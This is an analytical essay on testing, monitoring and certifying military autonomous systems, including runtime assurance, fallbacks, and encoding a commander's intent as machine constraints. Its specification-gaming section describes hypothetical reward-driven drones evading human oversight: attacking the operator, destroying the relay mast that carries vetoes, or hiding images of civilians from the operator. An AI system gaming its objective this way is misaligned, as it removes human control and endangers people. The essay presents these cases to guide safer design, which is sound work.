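Suppose testers cut a drone's radio link 300 times, and every time it flies home safely. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 trials, p is just under 1%. If the drone really failed 1% of the time, 300 trials without a failure would happen only about one time in 20. To get the bound below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

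A commander should judge a 1% failure rate by its consequences in use. If a fleet loses its links 100 times a week, it loses an average of one drone a week at that rate, which may be acceptable for cheap drones but not for armed ones that come down in a town.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but trials on the same flight share an aircraft, crew and weather. The usual statistical correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in a group and r is the correlation between them. If testers cut the link 30 times on each of ten flights and the correlation is 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so the 300 trials are equivalent to only about 44 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 7%. The results also apply only to the version of the software that was tested. The US testing manual for AI says that repeated training runs on the same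 data can produce different models, so developers who retrain a model can't assume that the old model's results still hold.

The trials must also resemble real use, but an enemy can choose conditions that the trials rarely or never covered. A measured failure rate is an average over the situations that testers happened to sample. Suppose a drone fails to return in exactly one of the 65,536 combinations, and fails there every time. Three hundred random trials would have a more than 99% chance of missing that combination. In peacetime this hardly matters, because the weather will rarely produce it either. But an enemy who discovers it can produce it every day, which raises the failure rate from almost zero to whatever share of flights the enemy can reach. Testers would need roughly 200,000 random trials for a 95% chance of meeting that combination even once. It is more effective to employ people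 who search for weaknesses as an enemy would, though they can try only the tricks they think of.

Combat is the most realistic test because it includes a real enemy, which no test range can fully reproduce. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes Project Agincourt, an initiative that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth started in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. Its leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the department expands and which it cuts. They didn't specify when operational testing would begin. Combat is a poor setting for controlled tests, however. When a drone fails to come back, its crew may never learn whether the cause was a missile or a software fault. The enemy also learns from each encounter, so last month's results may no longer apply.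 Failures can also endanger people nearby who never agreed to take part in a test.

### What US testing policy requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, sets out how the US military should run operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. These tests check whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. The manual separates data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second, and share the third with the testers for checking the finished model. The testers keep the fourth, independent set to themselves.

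The independent set must not share any examples with the others. It has to represent realistic operations, contain both familiar and unfamiliar cases, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. For the vessel model, it might include research ships, seas rougher than the permitted range and a frozen video frame. Keeping the set secret matters because developers who know the test images can adjust the model to handle them, perhaps without meaning to, and the test then no longer shows how the model handles other images.

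Testers have to define their own criteria for when they have tested enough. The Department of Defense suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and how closely they match the environment where forces will use the system, including which features occur together there. Testers need both measures because photographs of tractors, for example, would differ greatly from the vessel model's training data but wouldn't test how it performs at sea.

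The policy also requires test plans to account for anything in the environment that could push a system outside its expected bounds. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its "expected performance envelope". Tests of how well a system survives attack must include techniques such as data poisoning and evasion, in which an attacker alters inputs to deceive the model. This partly addresses the adversary problem, because testers no longer rely on random conditions alone.

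The largest gap is in the manual's scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and explicitly doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types". It therefore covers the vessel model, but not a drone that learned to manoeuvre by trial and error or a planning tool built on a language model. The department promised to update the policy when procedures for such systems mature. The Department of Defense's list, *DoD Manuals & Publications*, shows no change to the manual, but it records no change to any manual after May 2025. Washington Headquarters Services, which publishes the department's policies, listed no revision to it for mid-January to early May 2026. The manual still tells test planners to consider hallucinations, a failure usually associated with the generative systems it excludes.

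### From test results to permission

No single method gives enough evidence, so the US Department of Defense recommends combining the results in an assurance case, a structured argument in which smaller assurance claims, like those for the ODD's ranges, support one larger claim. For the patrol drone, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe and useful over a particular strait. This claim would rest on smaller ones about the accuracy of the drone's labels, the monitor that detects when it leaves its domain, and the fallback that follows. Live flights could support the claim about labels, and a mathematical proof might support part of the claim about the fallback.

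Laying out the argument this way makes gaps easier to see. If nobody has tested the fallback in strong winds, the main claim is unsupported in those conditions, however accurate the labels are. But the team that writes the argument usually wants the system to pass and may not think of the claim that would make it fail, so somebody outside the programme should look for such claims.

Task-based certification then limits the system to what the evidence supports. Testers certify it for particular tasks and add more as it improves, much as an air force qualifies a pilot to fly by day before qualifying them to fly at night. The patrol drone might first receive a certificate to label ships in calm water by day. A certificate for rough water could follow after more flights, and the testers could withhold one for night patrols indefinitely. The department warns that judging tasks with complex decisions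 can be subjective. Keeping track of certificates also takes work when different units have different versions of the software.

Certifying a system by task has a weakness, because conditions can change while the task stays the same. A drone certified for harbour patrol has shown that it can patrol the harbours the testers chose, but it may not cope with a harbour full of wrecks. Each certificate should therefore refer to the ODD for that task.

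### Monitoring during use

Approving a system for certain conditions doesn't help if nobody notices when it leaves them. The simplest runtime monitor compares a sensor or clock reading with a limit, as the altimeter check does for the vessel model. Such checks are easy to run and understand, but their designers have to decide how early they should trigger. For example, a drone might have to land before the wind at its base exceeds 25 knots. If the drone is 90 minutes from home and the wind is rising by 4 knots an hour, the wind will rise another 6 knots during the return flight, so the monitor has to turn the drone back at 19 knots rather than 25.

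A value that hovers around a limit causes another difficulty. If the drone stopped labelling a vessel whenever its estimated distance passed 4,000 metres and resumed as soon as it fell below, small errors in the estimate could switch the label on and off every few seconds. Designers usually prevent this by setting two thresholds, so that labelling stops at 4,000 metres and resumes only at, say, 3,800.

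Direct checks can't catch conditions that no sensor measures. For these, developers can use a statistical detector, which estimates how much an input differs from the training data. One simple type treats a low confidence score from the model as a warning. Another measures how far an image lies from the training images in the model's internal representation. Someone has to choose a threshold for either type, and a stricter one catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms.

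Published error rates for detecting unfamiliar inputs are high enough to matter. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) tested detectors on small photographs, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. In one comparison, a simple method based on the network's confidence let through 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, while their improved method let through 4.3%. But they used some unfamiliar images to tune the improved method, and developers won't have examples of a deception that an enemy hasn't used yet.

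Even a detector with the better figure would cause problems on patrol. Suppose a drone takes 10,000 images a day and 100 of them show something unfamiliar. The detector would catch about 96 of the 100, but it would also raise a false alarm on 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 images. About five in six alarms would be false, and an analyst might soon start to ignore all of them.

The same detector is more useful for spotting a change across many images. If 5% of familiar images normally raise an alarm, 200 images should produce about ten alarms. Thirty would be very unlikely by chance if the images are reasonably independent. An analyst could then conclude that something about the sea or the shipping has changed, even if the detector can't identify which ships are odd. It might pick up a change such as merchant captains painting crosses on their decks. It would help less against a warship disguised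 as an ordinary ferry, because the disguise is meant to look familiar.

The Department of Defense requires testers to enable timely detection of data drift and to support monitoring in the field, with measures such as automated alerts, ways to disengage a system, and a return to earlier versions or safer modes. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different AI project. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, but a monitor is harder to add after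 the design is finished.

### A simple controller that can take over

If a monitor only raises an alarm, somebody still has to act on it. In runtime assurance, the monitor can hand control to a backup. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network that nobody can fully verify, runs the system most of the time. The backup is a much simpler controller, with few enough functions that engineers can verify it thoroughly. The monitor switches to the backup when the complex controller is about to take the system into a dangerous state.

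The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the patrol drone must never go below 300 metres and is descending at 20 metres per second. The backup needs 60 metres to level off, the drone falls 10 metres between the monitor's half-second checks, and the altimeter may be wrong by 20 metres. The backup therefore has to take over at

300 + 60 + 10 + 20 = 390 metres

Above that height, the neural network may control the drone freely within the speeds the engineers used in the calculation. However, the drone can no longer descend quickly to 300 metres, even when that would be safe. Engineers can recover some of this height with a better altimeter or more frequent checks. A real system has many such limits at once, and the US Department of Defense describes determining this multidimensional boundary and checking against it in real time as a significant challenge. The monitor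 also uses computing power, adds complexity and needs its own tests.

Runtime assurance already works on crewed aircraft. The US Air Force has fitted its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to F-16 fighters since 2014 to protect pilots who lose consciousness in hard turns or fail to notice they are diving toward the ground. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. When a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at more than 8 g, and his F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet. The system began to pull up below 9,000 feet, and the pilot regained consciousness and flew home. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

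In this case the complex controller that nobody can verify is the pilot. The designers ranked avoiding a collision below two other requirements, that the system must do no harm itself and must not get in the pilot's way, because pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them. Their problem was also unusually favourable, because the terrain is fixed and mapped, and pulling up is almost always right. An autonomous vehicle under fire has no manoeuvre that is nearly always safe.

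According to the US Department of Defense, a system with a validated runtime assurance manager can be certified on weaker evidence, because the manager intervenes when conditions exceed the accepted risk. That is reasonable for harms the monitor can detect and the backup can prevent. A verified backup can keep the drone above 300 metres whatever its neural network does. But it cannot detect that the network has labelled a ferry as a warship, so testers still need as much evidence about the labels as they would without the backup.

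### Choosing a fallback

Pulling up is a fallback that lasts a few seconds. If a system stays outside its domain for longer, its designers must choose among several responses, each of which depends on some part of the system still working.

| Fallback | Where it suits | What must still work | Main danger in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ground vehicle in cover; planning tool whose staff can manage without it | Brakes, or a clear notice that the tool has stopped | A stationary vehicle is easy to hit or capture and may block a road |
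| Return | Aircraft with enough fuel to get home | Navigation, and a safe route | The enemy can wait along the route or follow the aircraft to its base |
| Hold, by circling or waiting at a set place | Short interruptions, such as passing cloud | Position and fuel | A predictable pattern makes an easy target |
| Hand over to a human | Unusual situations that a person can judge | Radio link, a free operator and enough time | Jamming may cause the problem and cut the link as well |
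| Carry on with fewer functions | A fault that affects only one function | The remaining functions, without the lost one | Users may not notice what is missing |

Stopping is often right for an automated car because traffic rules, hazard lights and other drivers' wish to avoid a crash all protect it, but a stationary supply truck is a target for an enemy. Suppose that driving on through thick smoke gives the truck a 2% chance of crashing, while stopping for 20 minutes under enemy observation gives it a 10% chance of being destroyed. Driving on is safer for the truck. But if the road is full of refugees, a crash could kill many more people than the loss of the truck would, so stopping may be right. The developers can't settle this in advance for every road, so they should build and test more than one fallback and let the commander choose before the mission.

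An aircraft in flight can't stop when it leaves its domain, and a defensive system often shouldn't. If the software that aims a ship's guns at incoming missiles shuts down because the radar picture looks unfamiliar, the ship loses that protection during an attack. The usual fallback for a weapon is to hold fire, and US policy has a specific rule for an engagement that goes beyond its limits. Holding fire protects the people the weapon might hit, but it may endanger the people it is defending.

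Handing over to a human assumes that the human is ready. An operator who has been watching something else may need longer to understand the situation than the emergency lasts. Handovers also tend to happen together, because one storm or one jammer affects every drone in the area. If 12 drones hand over to one operator at once and each handover takes two minutes, the last drone waits 22 minutes. A test with a single drone would not reveal this delay. Designers should therefore give each drone something to do while it waits, and test the whole group with the number of operators that a unit will actually have.

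Carrying on with fewer functions often keeps the system most useful. If the vessel model's camera fails, the drone can still fly and relay radio messages. But the reduced system has its own domain, and the developers have to show that it works without the lost function. If the flight software used the same camera to avoid other aircraft, the drone has lost that ability as well as the vessel labels.

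When a decision-support system leaves its domain, it usually withholds its answer, marks it as unreliable or shows the data without a recommendation. The vessel model, for example, could send images without labels, which would take the analyst longer to assess but would not mislead them. This fallback works only while the staff can still do the job themselves. A headquarters that has planned every convoy with a tool for a year may take much longer to plan one by hand, so it should practise without the tool.

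Testers have to try the fallbacks as thoroughly as normal operation. The US Department of Defense recommends failure path testing, in which testers deliberately cause events that lead to failure, such as invalid inputs, slow networks and crashed programs, and check that the system reports the error and recovers or degrades gracefully. The department acknowledges that mapping every failure path is difficult in a complex system. Testers also need to trigger the fallback from awkward starting points, because a drone that returns reliably from level flight may not do so from a steep turn with little fuel left. CNAS argues that safety rules for tests should reflect the different risk to human life when a system has no crew. Testers might then be allowed to push an uncrewed aircraft until it crashes over an empty range, which would reveal more about its limits than a careful demonstration.

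### How an enemy could force a fallback

An enemy can also trigger a fallback deliberately. If drones fly home whenever their satellite positions disagree with their other sensors, someone with a transmitter can send them home without shooting any down. Smoke may be enough to stop a vehicle that halts when its cameras are obscured. The enemy may be able to learn what triggers the response from a few days of watching, without access to the software. The force can then lose its patrols even though each fallback works as the testers intended.

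Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the risk of false triggers, but the system would then continue in some conditions where it is unreliable. Designers can require two independent signs of trouble before a disruptive fallback, such as a position error together with an unexpected compass reading. This makes it harder to cause a false trigger deliberately, but may delay the response to a real fault. Designers can also make the fallback gradual. A drone that detects signs of false satellite signals could first stop using them and navigate by its motion sensors. Because the errors of these sensors build up over time, the drone would turn back once its position became too uncertain.

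Another option is to vary the response. If some drones hold while others return by different routes, an enemy can't drive them all away with one signal or wait beneath a single route home. Variation also makes the group harder to test and harder for friendly air defences to recognise. A commander might accept these drawbacks for small reconnaissance drones over enemy territory but not for large aircraft that share the sky with helicopters.

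Keeping the thresholds secret helps for a while, but operators have to know roughly when a system will fall back, or they will mistake a fallback for a malfunction. The unit can record where and when fallbacks occur and look for patterns. Three fallbacks in a week of storms need no further explanation. But if three happened at the same bend in a river, in clear weather and just before enemy convoys crossed, the unit would have reason to look for a jammer and to send a crewed aircraft next time.

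## How much of a commander's intent can be written down?

Developers who want a machine to follow a commander's intent should first ask how well people do it. Few researchers have tested this. In *Military Review*, Lawrence Shattuck (2000) described an experiment with four US Army battalions, each with a battalion commander and four company commanders.

Each battalion received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. The battalion commanders and their staffs had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write theirs and brief them back, a step that is supposed to reveal misunderstandings. An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, the companies could no longer carry out their task but could still serve the battalion commander's wider aim. In the second, they had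 succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. According to Shattuck, the intent statements contained enough information to guide a response to both.

The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do, then judged whether the company commanders' actual decisions matched. They counted 17 of the 32 responses (53%) as matches. In three of these, the company commander had misinterpreted the situation and reached the expected decision by luck. In another three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate's reasoning was broadly right. Without those six, 11 responses (34%) matched.

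The lower figure may be too strict, because mission command lets subordinates choose the method, and a decision that surprises the commander can still serve the intent. Removing only the lucky matches leaves 14 of 32, or 44%. The sample is also small, and the 32 responses weren't independent, because each company commander gave two. Even if they had been independent, 11 matches would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 20% and 52%.

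The successful company commanders first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. The others generally didn't refer to the statement. Some lacked tactical knowledge, some waited for more information, and some kept to their assigned mission after events elsewhere had put the larger aim at risk. In a few cases, the two commanders disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant.

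The experiment involved no machines, so it can't show how often one would match a commander's intent. It does show that human subordinates are an imperfect standard for judging machines. Software can process the intent statement every time, which would remove one common human error, but it could easily keep to a task that no longer makes sense or use a different definition of "delay". If copies of one program replaced sixteen company commanders, they may also all make the same mistake at once instead of different ones.

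### What commanders leave unsaid

A commander never states everything that subordinates need to know. The Canadian defence researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann distinguished explicit intent, which the commander puts into words, from implicit intent, which subordinates are expected to supply from their training, the army's customs, their wider culture and their experience of that commander. A company's orders to hold a crossroads until dusk, for example, probably won't include instructions to keep some ammunition for the night, take in a neighbouring unit's wounded or warn somebody if the enemy bypasses the crossroads, but the commander would be angry if the company did none of these things.

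The German army relied heavily on implicit intent. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and military theorist, who thought the secret of German command was "what's unstated or not communicated to one another". Officers who already agreed on the basics could give short orders and act on them quickly. Shattuck argues that the US Army lost part of this approach when it adopted commander's intent, which first appeared in its main operations manual in 1982. The 1993 edition defined what an intent statement should contain but didn't discuss the trust, social norms and personal knowledge of subordinates that had made such statements work in Germany.

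His experiment gives only weak evidence about how people acquire this knowledge. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer were no better at matching the intent. But with 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The company commanders may also have spent that time on routine work that taught them little about how their commander thought. Shattuck recommends that commanders explain their reasoning as well as their decisions, so that subordinates learn to reason in a similar way.

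A machine hasn't been through officer training or served under the commander. Its developers can write down some of what an officer learns that way, and a model trained on human writing may have picked up more, but it may still lack the particular knowledge an order depends on. For a truck that carries water along one road, developers might be able to list most of what matters. A company attack involves far more, and the list would keep growing because each new instruction has exceptions. For example, "Keep some ammunition for the night" is bad advice if the company is about to be overrun that afternoon.

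### Sorting an intent statement

Even the explicit part of a commander's intent varies widely. Shattuck cites a study in which the psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. Shattuck also quotes officers who disagreed about whether a statement should have two elements or five. In *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent*, US Navy Captain Bill Shafley complains that people can seldom understand the statements, let alone act on them. He blames a process in which staffs fill in standard headings such as "key tasks" and "end state". Software built to read those headings would get well-structured input, but that input might contain little of what the commander thought.

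Shattuck reprints a statement by a brigade commander at the National Training Center in California, where US units fight mock battles. The brigade had to protect the corps's rear by attacking west through a valley and destroying the leading enemy battalion. The table lists some phrases from the statement and separates what a machine could receive from what an officer would have to add. A phase line is a line on the map that units use to coordinate their movement.

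| Phrase in the statement | What a machine could receive | What an officer adds from training |
|---|---|---|
| Between two named phase lines | An area with exact boundaries | Whether to pursue an enemy just beyond the line |
| One task force is the "main effort" | A priority for artillery and supplies | How much the other units should give up for it |
| Attack "rapidly" | A minimum speed, once somebody chooses one | How much risk the extra speed is worth |
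| "Destroy" the leading battalion | A number of vehicles to disable | When the unit can no longer fight, so the attack can stop |
| Seize "defensible terrain" | Slopes and lines of sight from a map | Which ground suits these defenders against this enemy |
| Protect the corps's rear | The area to protect | Which new threat would justify abandoning the attack |

Areas and priorities are the easiest to translate. Times would be easy too, but this statement gives no deadline. Words like "rapidly" can be translated only after someone makes a decision the commander left open. The purpose, in the last row, is the hardest to translate and also the part a subordinate needs most when the plan fails.

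Shattuck thinks this was a poor intent statement, because most of it told each unit what to do. If a unit failed at one of those tasks, it had failed to meet the intent, even if another approach would have worked. Later in the exercise, a battalion commander asked what his mission was. The brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, told him to "take care of this", because otherwise the task force would not be able to get through. Shattuck says this instruction was arguably much clearer than the written statement.

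It would be much less clear to a machine, because the battalion commander already knew what "this" was, where the task force was going and what might stop it. The written statement, with its hill, grid reference and phase lines, would give a planning program far more usable information. An intent statement that suits people can therefore be a bad input for software, and rewriting it for software can make it less useful to them. A headquarters that commands both may need two versions, and somebody will have to check that they still agree after each change.

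An order can also be converted almost completely into machine instructions and still leave out something essential. Moshe Dayan, who commanded Israel's forces in the Sinai in 1956, said he could show a unit commander the Suez Canal on a map, name the route and demand arrival within 48 hours. A navigation program could accept all three instructions. But Dayan later recognised that giving his brigades so much independence had left them uncoordinated, and on one occasion a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. A machine given only the destination, route and deadline would also have had no instruction to help them.

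Timing makes the problem harder because commanders write their intent for the battle they expect, and by the time subordinates need to consult it, the situation has changed. People can often work out what the commander would have said about the new situation. A machine can do this only if its designers have given it some way to connect the new situation to the commander's purpose.

### Conflicts and loopholes

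The same difficulty arises earlier, when developers write requirements for how a system should behave. The US Department of Defense warns that such requirements are often "incomplete" or "poorly defined". One reason is that people fill gaps in instructions without noticing, so a requirement that a driver would understand at once may leave out information a machine needs.

A driverless truck in a supply convoy might be given two rules. It must stay at least 100 metres behind the vehicle in front, so that a single shell can't hit both, and it must keep that vehicle in view, so that it doesn't get lost. It can do both in clear air, but not when dust cuts visibility to 60 metres. A human driver knows what each rule is for, so they might close up on a confusing track or hang back on a straight road under shellfire. The truck's software has to follow whatever ranking its developers gave the two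 rules. If they gave none, it may find no acceptable plan and stop. Both rules are reasonable, and testers who drove the convoy only on clear days would see the truck follow them every time and never discover the conflict.

Under a third requirement, the truck must not stand still for more than ten minutes, because a stationary vehicle is easy to hit. A wreck blocks the road, so the truck drives slowly in circles in an open field until the road is clear. This meets the requirement, but it burns fuel and raises a column of dust that the enemy can see from miles away. The developers wanted the truck to be hard to find and hit, and measured that by how long it stood still.

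This is called specification gaming, where a system satisfies the goal it was given but defeats the purpose behind it. It differs from an ordinary malfunction, such as failing to notice the wreck, because the software is doing what its instructions reward. The system doesn't need to be malicious or understand that it is cheating. A program that searches for plans with high scores will choose a bad plan if the score leaves out whatever makes it bad. Better search can make this worse, because it finds strange plans that a weaker program would miss.

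Hepworth and colleagues give a milder hypothetical example of a badly specified goal. A supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, gives too much weight to familiar data when the vehicle chooses which radio beacon to follow. Soldiers might conclude that the vehicle has grown fond of the sergeant and treat it like a military dog. The behaviour is harmless here, but soldiers who mistake it for affection could be slower to report a fault that might matter more on another mission.

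The best-known military story about specification gaming describes a simulation that never took place. In 2023, reports spread that a simulated US Air Force drone had turned on its operator because the operator kept stopping it from attacking its targets. The officer who had told the story later called it a thought experiment. It is not evidence of how any system has behaved, but its logic can still be checked.

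Suppose a drone's software earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator vetoes three of every ten strikes. Over ten sites, it earns 70 points with the operator and 100 without. A program that could attack the operator and predict the effect on its score would rank that plan first. Most simple targeting software couldn't do this, because it has no model of the operator and can't choose targets outside a fixed list. Subtracting points for harming the operator would leave other ways to avoid vetoes, such as destroying the radio mast that relays them.

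A better change would be to require approval for each strike, so that the drone scores nothing when the operator can't answer. But its software would then score more whenever the operator approved more strikes. If the software also chose which pictures the operator saw, it could raise its score by leaving out those that showed civilians. Each change closes one loophole, and the developers then have to look for the next. They would make more progress by making such actions impossible for the software, for example by having a separate program choose the pictures.

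A human crew on the spot can notice a bad instruction and ignore it. The US Department of Defense points out that autonomous systems shift responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Those people have to supply much of the implicit intent, although they may never have met the commander and may have finished their work years before the operation.

### Which principles of mission command can a machine meet?

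In 2020, the security researcher Robert Bunker examined whether armed robots could work under mission command, going through the US Army's seven principles one by one. The Association of the United States Army, which published his paper, quotes him as writing that mission command is "solely focused on humans waging war". Hepworth and colleagues later reassessed six of the principles and were more optimistic, citing recent advances in AI. They propose "meaningful human command", in which machines work within a human commander's intent without constant supervision.

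| Principle | Can a machine meet it? Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in the sense of functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Viher (2020), who reviewed Bunker's paper in the Croatian journal *Strategos*, gives the reasons for the earlier verdicts. Bunker thought machines could be competent and accept risk because both could come from calculation. They could share a logical understanding of a mission but not a moral one. They could follow intent and orders and show initiative only where the problem was mathematically well defined, and he expected them to do much worse than people as situations became more complex. He ruled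 out trust because he considered it an emotion that grows from shared experience.

The argument from complexity was partly a judgement about the AI of its time, when the clearest successes were in games such as chess, Go and poker. AI systems have since become much better at tasks without fixed rules, so developers would need to test that argument again. The argument about trust depends less on the state of the technology, and Hepworth and colleagues accept it. They add that a commander can still have confidence in a machine, even though the machine can't trust the commander.

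Under *Auftragstaktik*, subordinates dared to act despite the risk to their careers because they trusted their superiors to support decisions made in good faith. A machine doesn't need that reassurance. The commander's trust in the subordinate is harder to replace. A commander who knows a captain well can often guess what the captain will do in a situation neither has met before. With a machine, the commander has test results, which give little information about how it will behave outside its operational design domain.

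Hepworth and colleagues argue that a machine can share an understanding of a mission by holding a working model of the mission, its objectives and its constraints. But they report that researchers have so far measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has defined or measured the machine's side. Nobody can yet confirm, therefore, that a particular system has this understanding.

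They argue that intent and orders both supply objectives and constraints that a machine can use to choose a plan. This is true of the middle column in the table of the brigade's phrases, but not of the last column, where an officer has to decide how much speed is worth or when to abandon the attack. They acknowledge that a real mission would need the intent encoded in a form that a machine could act on, so their conclusion assumes that somebody has already solved the hardest part of the problem. Their main example, the evacuation vehicle, is also fictional and behaves well because the story was written that way.

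The same vehicle is their example of disciplined initiative. When a fallen tree blocks its route, it finds a detour that nobody had programmed for that event. The detour is useful, but the vehicle is still carrying out the task it was given. Suppose the wounded soldier dies on the way, and the vehicle passes three others who need surgery. A human driver would probably stop for them, knowing why the army evacuates casualties. The order described the end state as this soldier's arrival in surgical care, so to do the same, the vehicle would have to infer a wider purpose that the commander never stated. If it could, the commander would also have to worry that it might sometimes infer the wrong one.

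Both papers say that machines can accept risk, but their arguments show only that machines can calculate it. A program might estimate that a faster route saves eight minutes and doubles the chance that the enemy sees the vehicle. Someone then has to decide whether those minutes are worth the danger to the rest of the platoon, and take responsibility if the decision is wrong, as the human commander does in the evacuation story.

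Developers could test some of this argument by repeating Shattuck's experiment with a machine. The commander would write an intent statement, and testers would write situations in which the task had become impossible or had finished early. The commander would say what the machine ought to do before seeing what it did. Human company commanders could answer the same questions to give a fair comparison. Shattuck suggests that units training their own officers use three to five situations and have both sides reason aloud. Testers could run hundreds of situations with software, although a commander would still have to judge the answers. Testers should also check why each answer matched the commander's, because three of the 17 matches in the original experiment were luck.

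## How is intent turned into constraints a machine can follow?

Turning a commander's stated intent into conditions that software can check and quantities it can compare takes five steps. A staff officer or a program splits the order into hard constraints, objectives, priorities and reporting conditions, gives each a measurable form, and looks for conflicts among them. The system then reports what it would do under those settings, and a named person approves them and keeps a record. The approval matters because the first three steps involve choices that the commander didn't make.

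Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional casualty evacuation in which a driverless vehicle takes an unconscious soldier to surgery. Their example shows how many such choices a short order can contain.

### Splitting the order

The table breaks down the commander's order to the vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues mention an allowable mission time but give no value for it, and every figure in the table except the 5% is invented.

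| Part of the order | Kind | Measurable form | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the soldier to surgical care | End state | Medics at the field hospital receive the soldier | Whether another hospital would do |
| Stay within the allowable time | Hard constraint | Arrive within 50 minutes of leaving | Who shortens the limit if the soldier gets worse |
| Take the second route | Starting plan | A marked track, 40 minutes long | When the vehicle may leave it |
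| Concealment before speed | Priority between two objectives | Minutes in enemy view; minutes of travel | How much delay a minute of concealment is worth |
| Report raised exposure | Reporting condition | More than 6 minutes in enemy view | Whether a forecast counts, or only what has happened |
| Notify if a deviation adds more than 5% | Reporting condition | Expected travel time above 42 minutes | Whether to wait for an answer |

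The order contains no prohibitions, because people would supply most of them without thinking. Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009) point out in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* that machines need them as explicit "negative tasks", such as not crossing a particular phase line. For the evacuation, somebody would have to add that the vehicle must keep out of a minefield and another unit's field of fire.

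Tolk and colleagues also separate states that a force wants to reach from states it wants to avoid. The difference changes what the software has to do, though they expect most people to find it trivial. Once the vehicle reaches the hospital, that part of the order is complete. But it has to stay hidden throughout the journey, so being seen at any point is a failure.

### Giving each part a measure

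"Exposure" could mean the chance that the enemy sees the vehicle, the time it spends in view, or the strength of its radio signal. A programmer might choose the number of minutes in view of enemy-held ground, which software can calculate from an elevation map. But the commander in the story chose the second route partly because its tree canopy hides the vehicle from drones. A measure that counted only ground observers would leave out that protection. The table's "minutes in enemy view" therefore has to include views from the air, and the software needs data on where the trees are.

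The 5% condition needs a baseline. Suppose dust slows the vehicle and adds one minute to the planned 40, and a detour around an obstacle then adds another 1.5. Neither delay exceeds two minutes, which is 5% of 40, but together they bring the total to 42.5. A program that compares each new plan only with the previous one would never report as long as each delay stayed under 5%, however late the vehicle became. It is safer to compare the latest estimate with the original 40 minutes and count every cause of delay.

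Somebody also has to decide how likely the vehicle must be to meet a time limit. If a route takes 47 minutes on average, with a roughly normal spread and a standard deviation of three minutes, the vehicle will miss a 50-minute limit about 16% of the time. A commander who wants a 95% chance of arriving in time should reject that route, because it would need a limit of nearly 52 minutes, but software that plans with averages would accept it.

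Some conditions have no natural threshold. Tolk and colleagues use the example of a logistical situation that is good enough for an attack. This has to be expressed as an amount of fuel and ammunition, but the right amount depends on the terrain, weather, enemy and training of the troops. A fixed number would be wrong in many situations, so the threshold has to be a function of those factors, and the developers must find evidence for the function too.

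### Hard constraints compared with weighted objectives

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the planned route near the start and the vehicle finds three alternatives. The figures here are invented. Route A crosses open ground and takes 39 minutes, with 9 minutes of exposure. Route B takes 41 minutes with 5 of exposure, and route C takes 47 with 2. All three meet the 50-minute limit.

If concealment has strict priority, the software compares exposure first and uses time only to break ties. It picks route C, which triggers a report because it takes more than 42 minutes. Route B needs no report because it stays below both the travel-time and exposure thresholds.

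The alternative is to combine the objectives into one score and choose the route with the lowest:

score = travel time + w × exposure

The weight w is the number of minutes of extra travel that the commander would accept to avoid one minute in enemy view.

| Route | Time | Exposure | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 3 | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 9 | **39.9** | 48 | 66 | Yes, exposure |
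| B | 41 | 5 | 41.5 | **46** | 56 | No |
| C | 47 | 2 | 47.2 | 49 | **53** | Yes, travel time |

The choice changes from A to B at w = 0.5 and from B to C at w = 2. A programmer can't work out from the order which weight to use. A weight of 3 follows the order literally here, but the commander may not have meant it literally. In the story, he passed over the most concealed of the original routes. If that route was fast enough for the casualty, he was willing to give up some concealment for speed, and B would suit him better than C.

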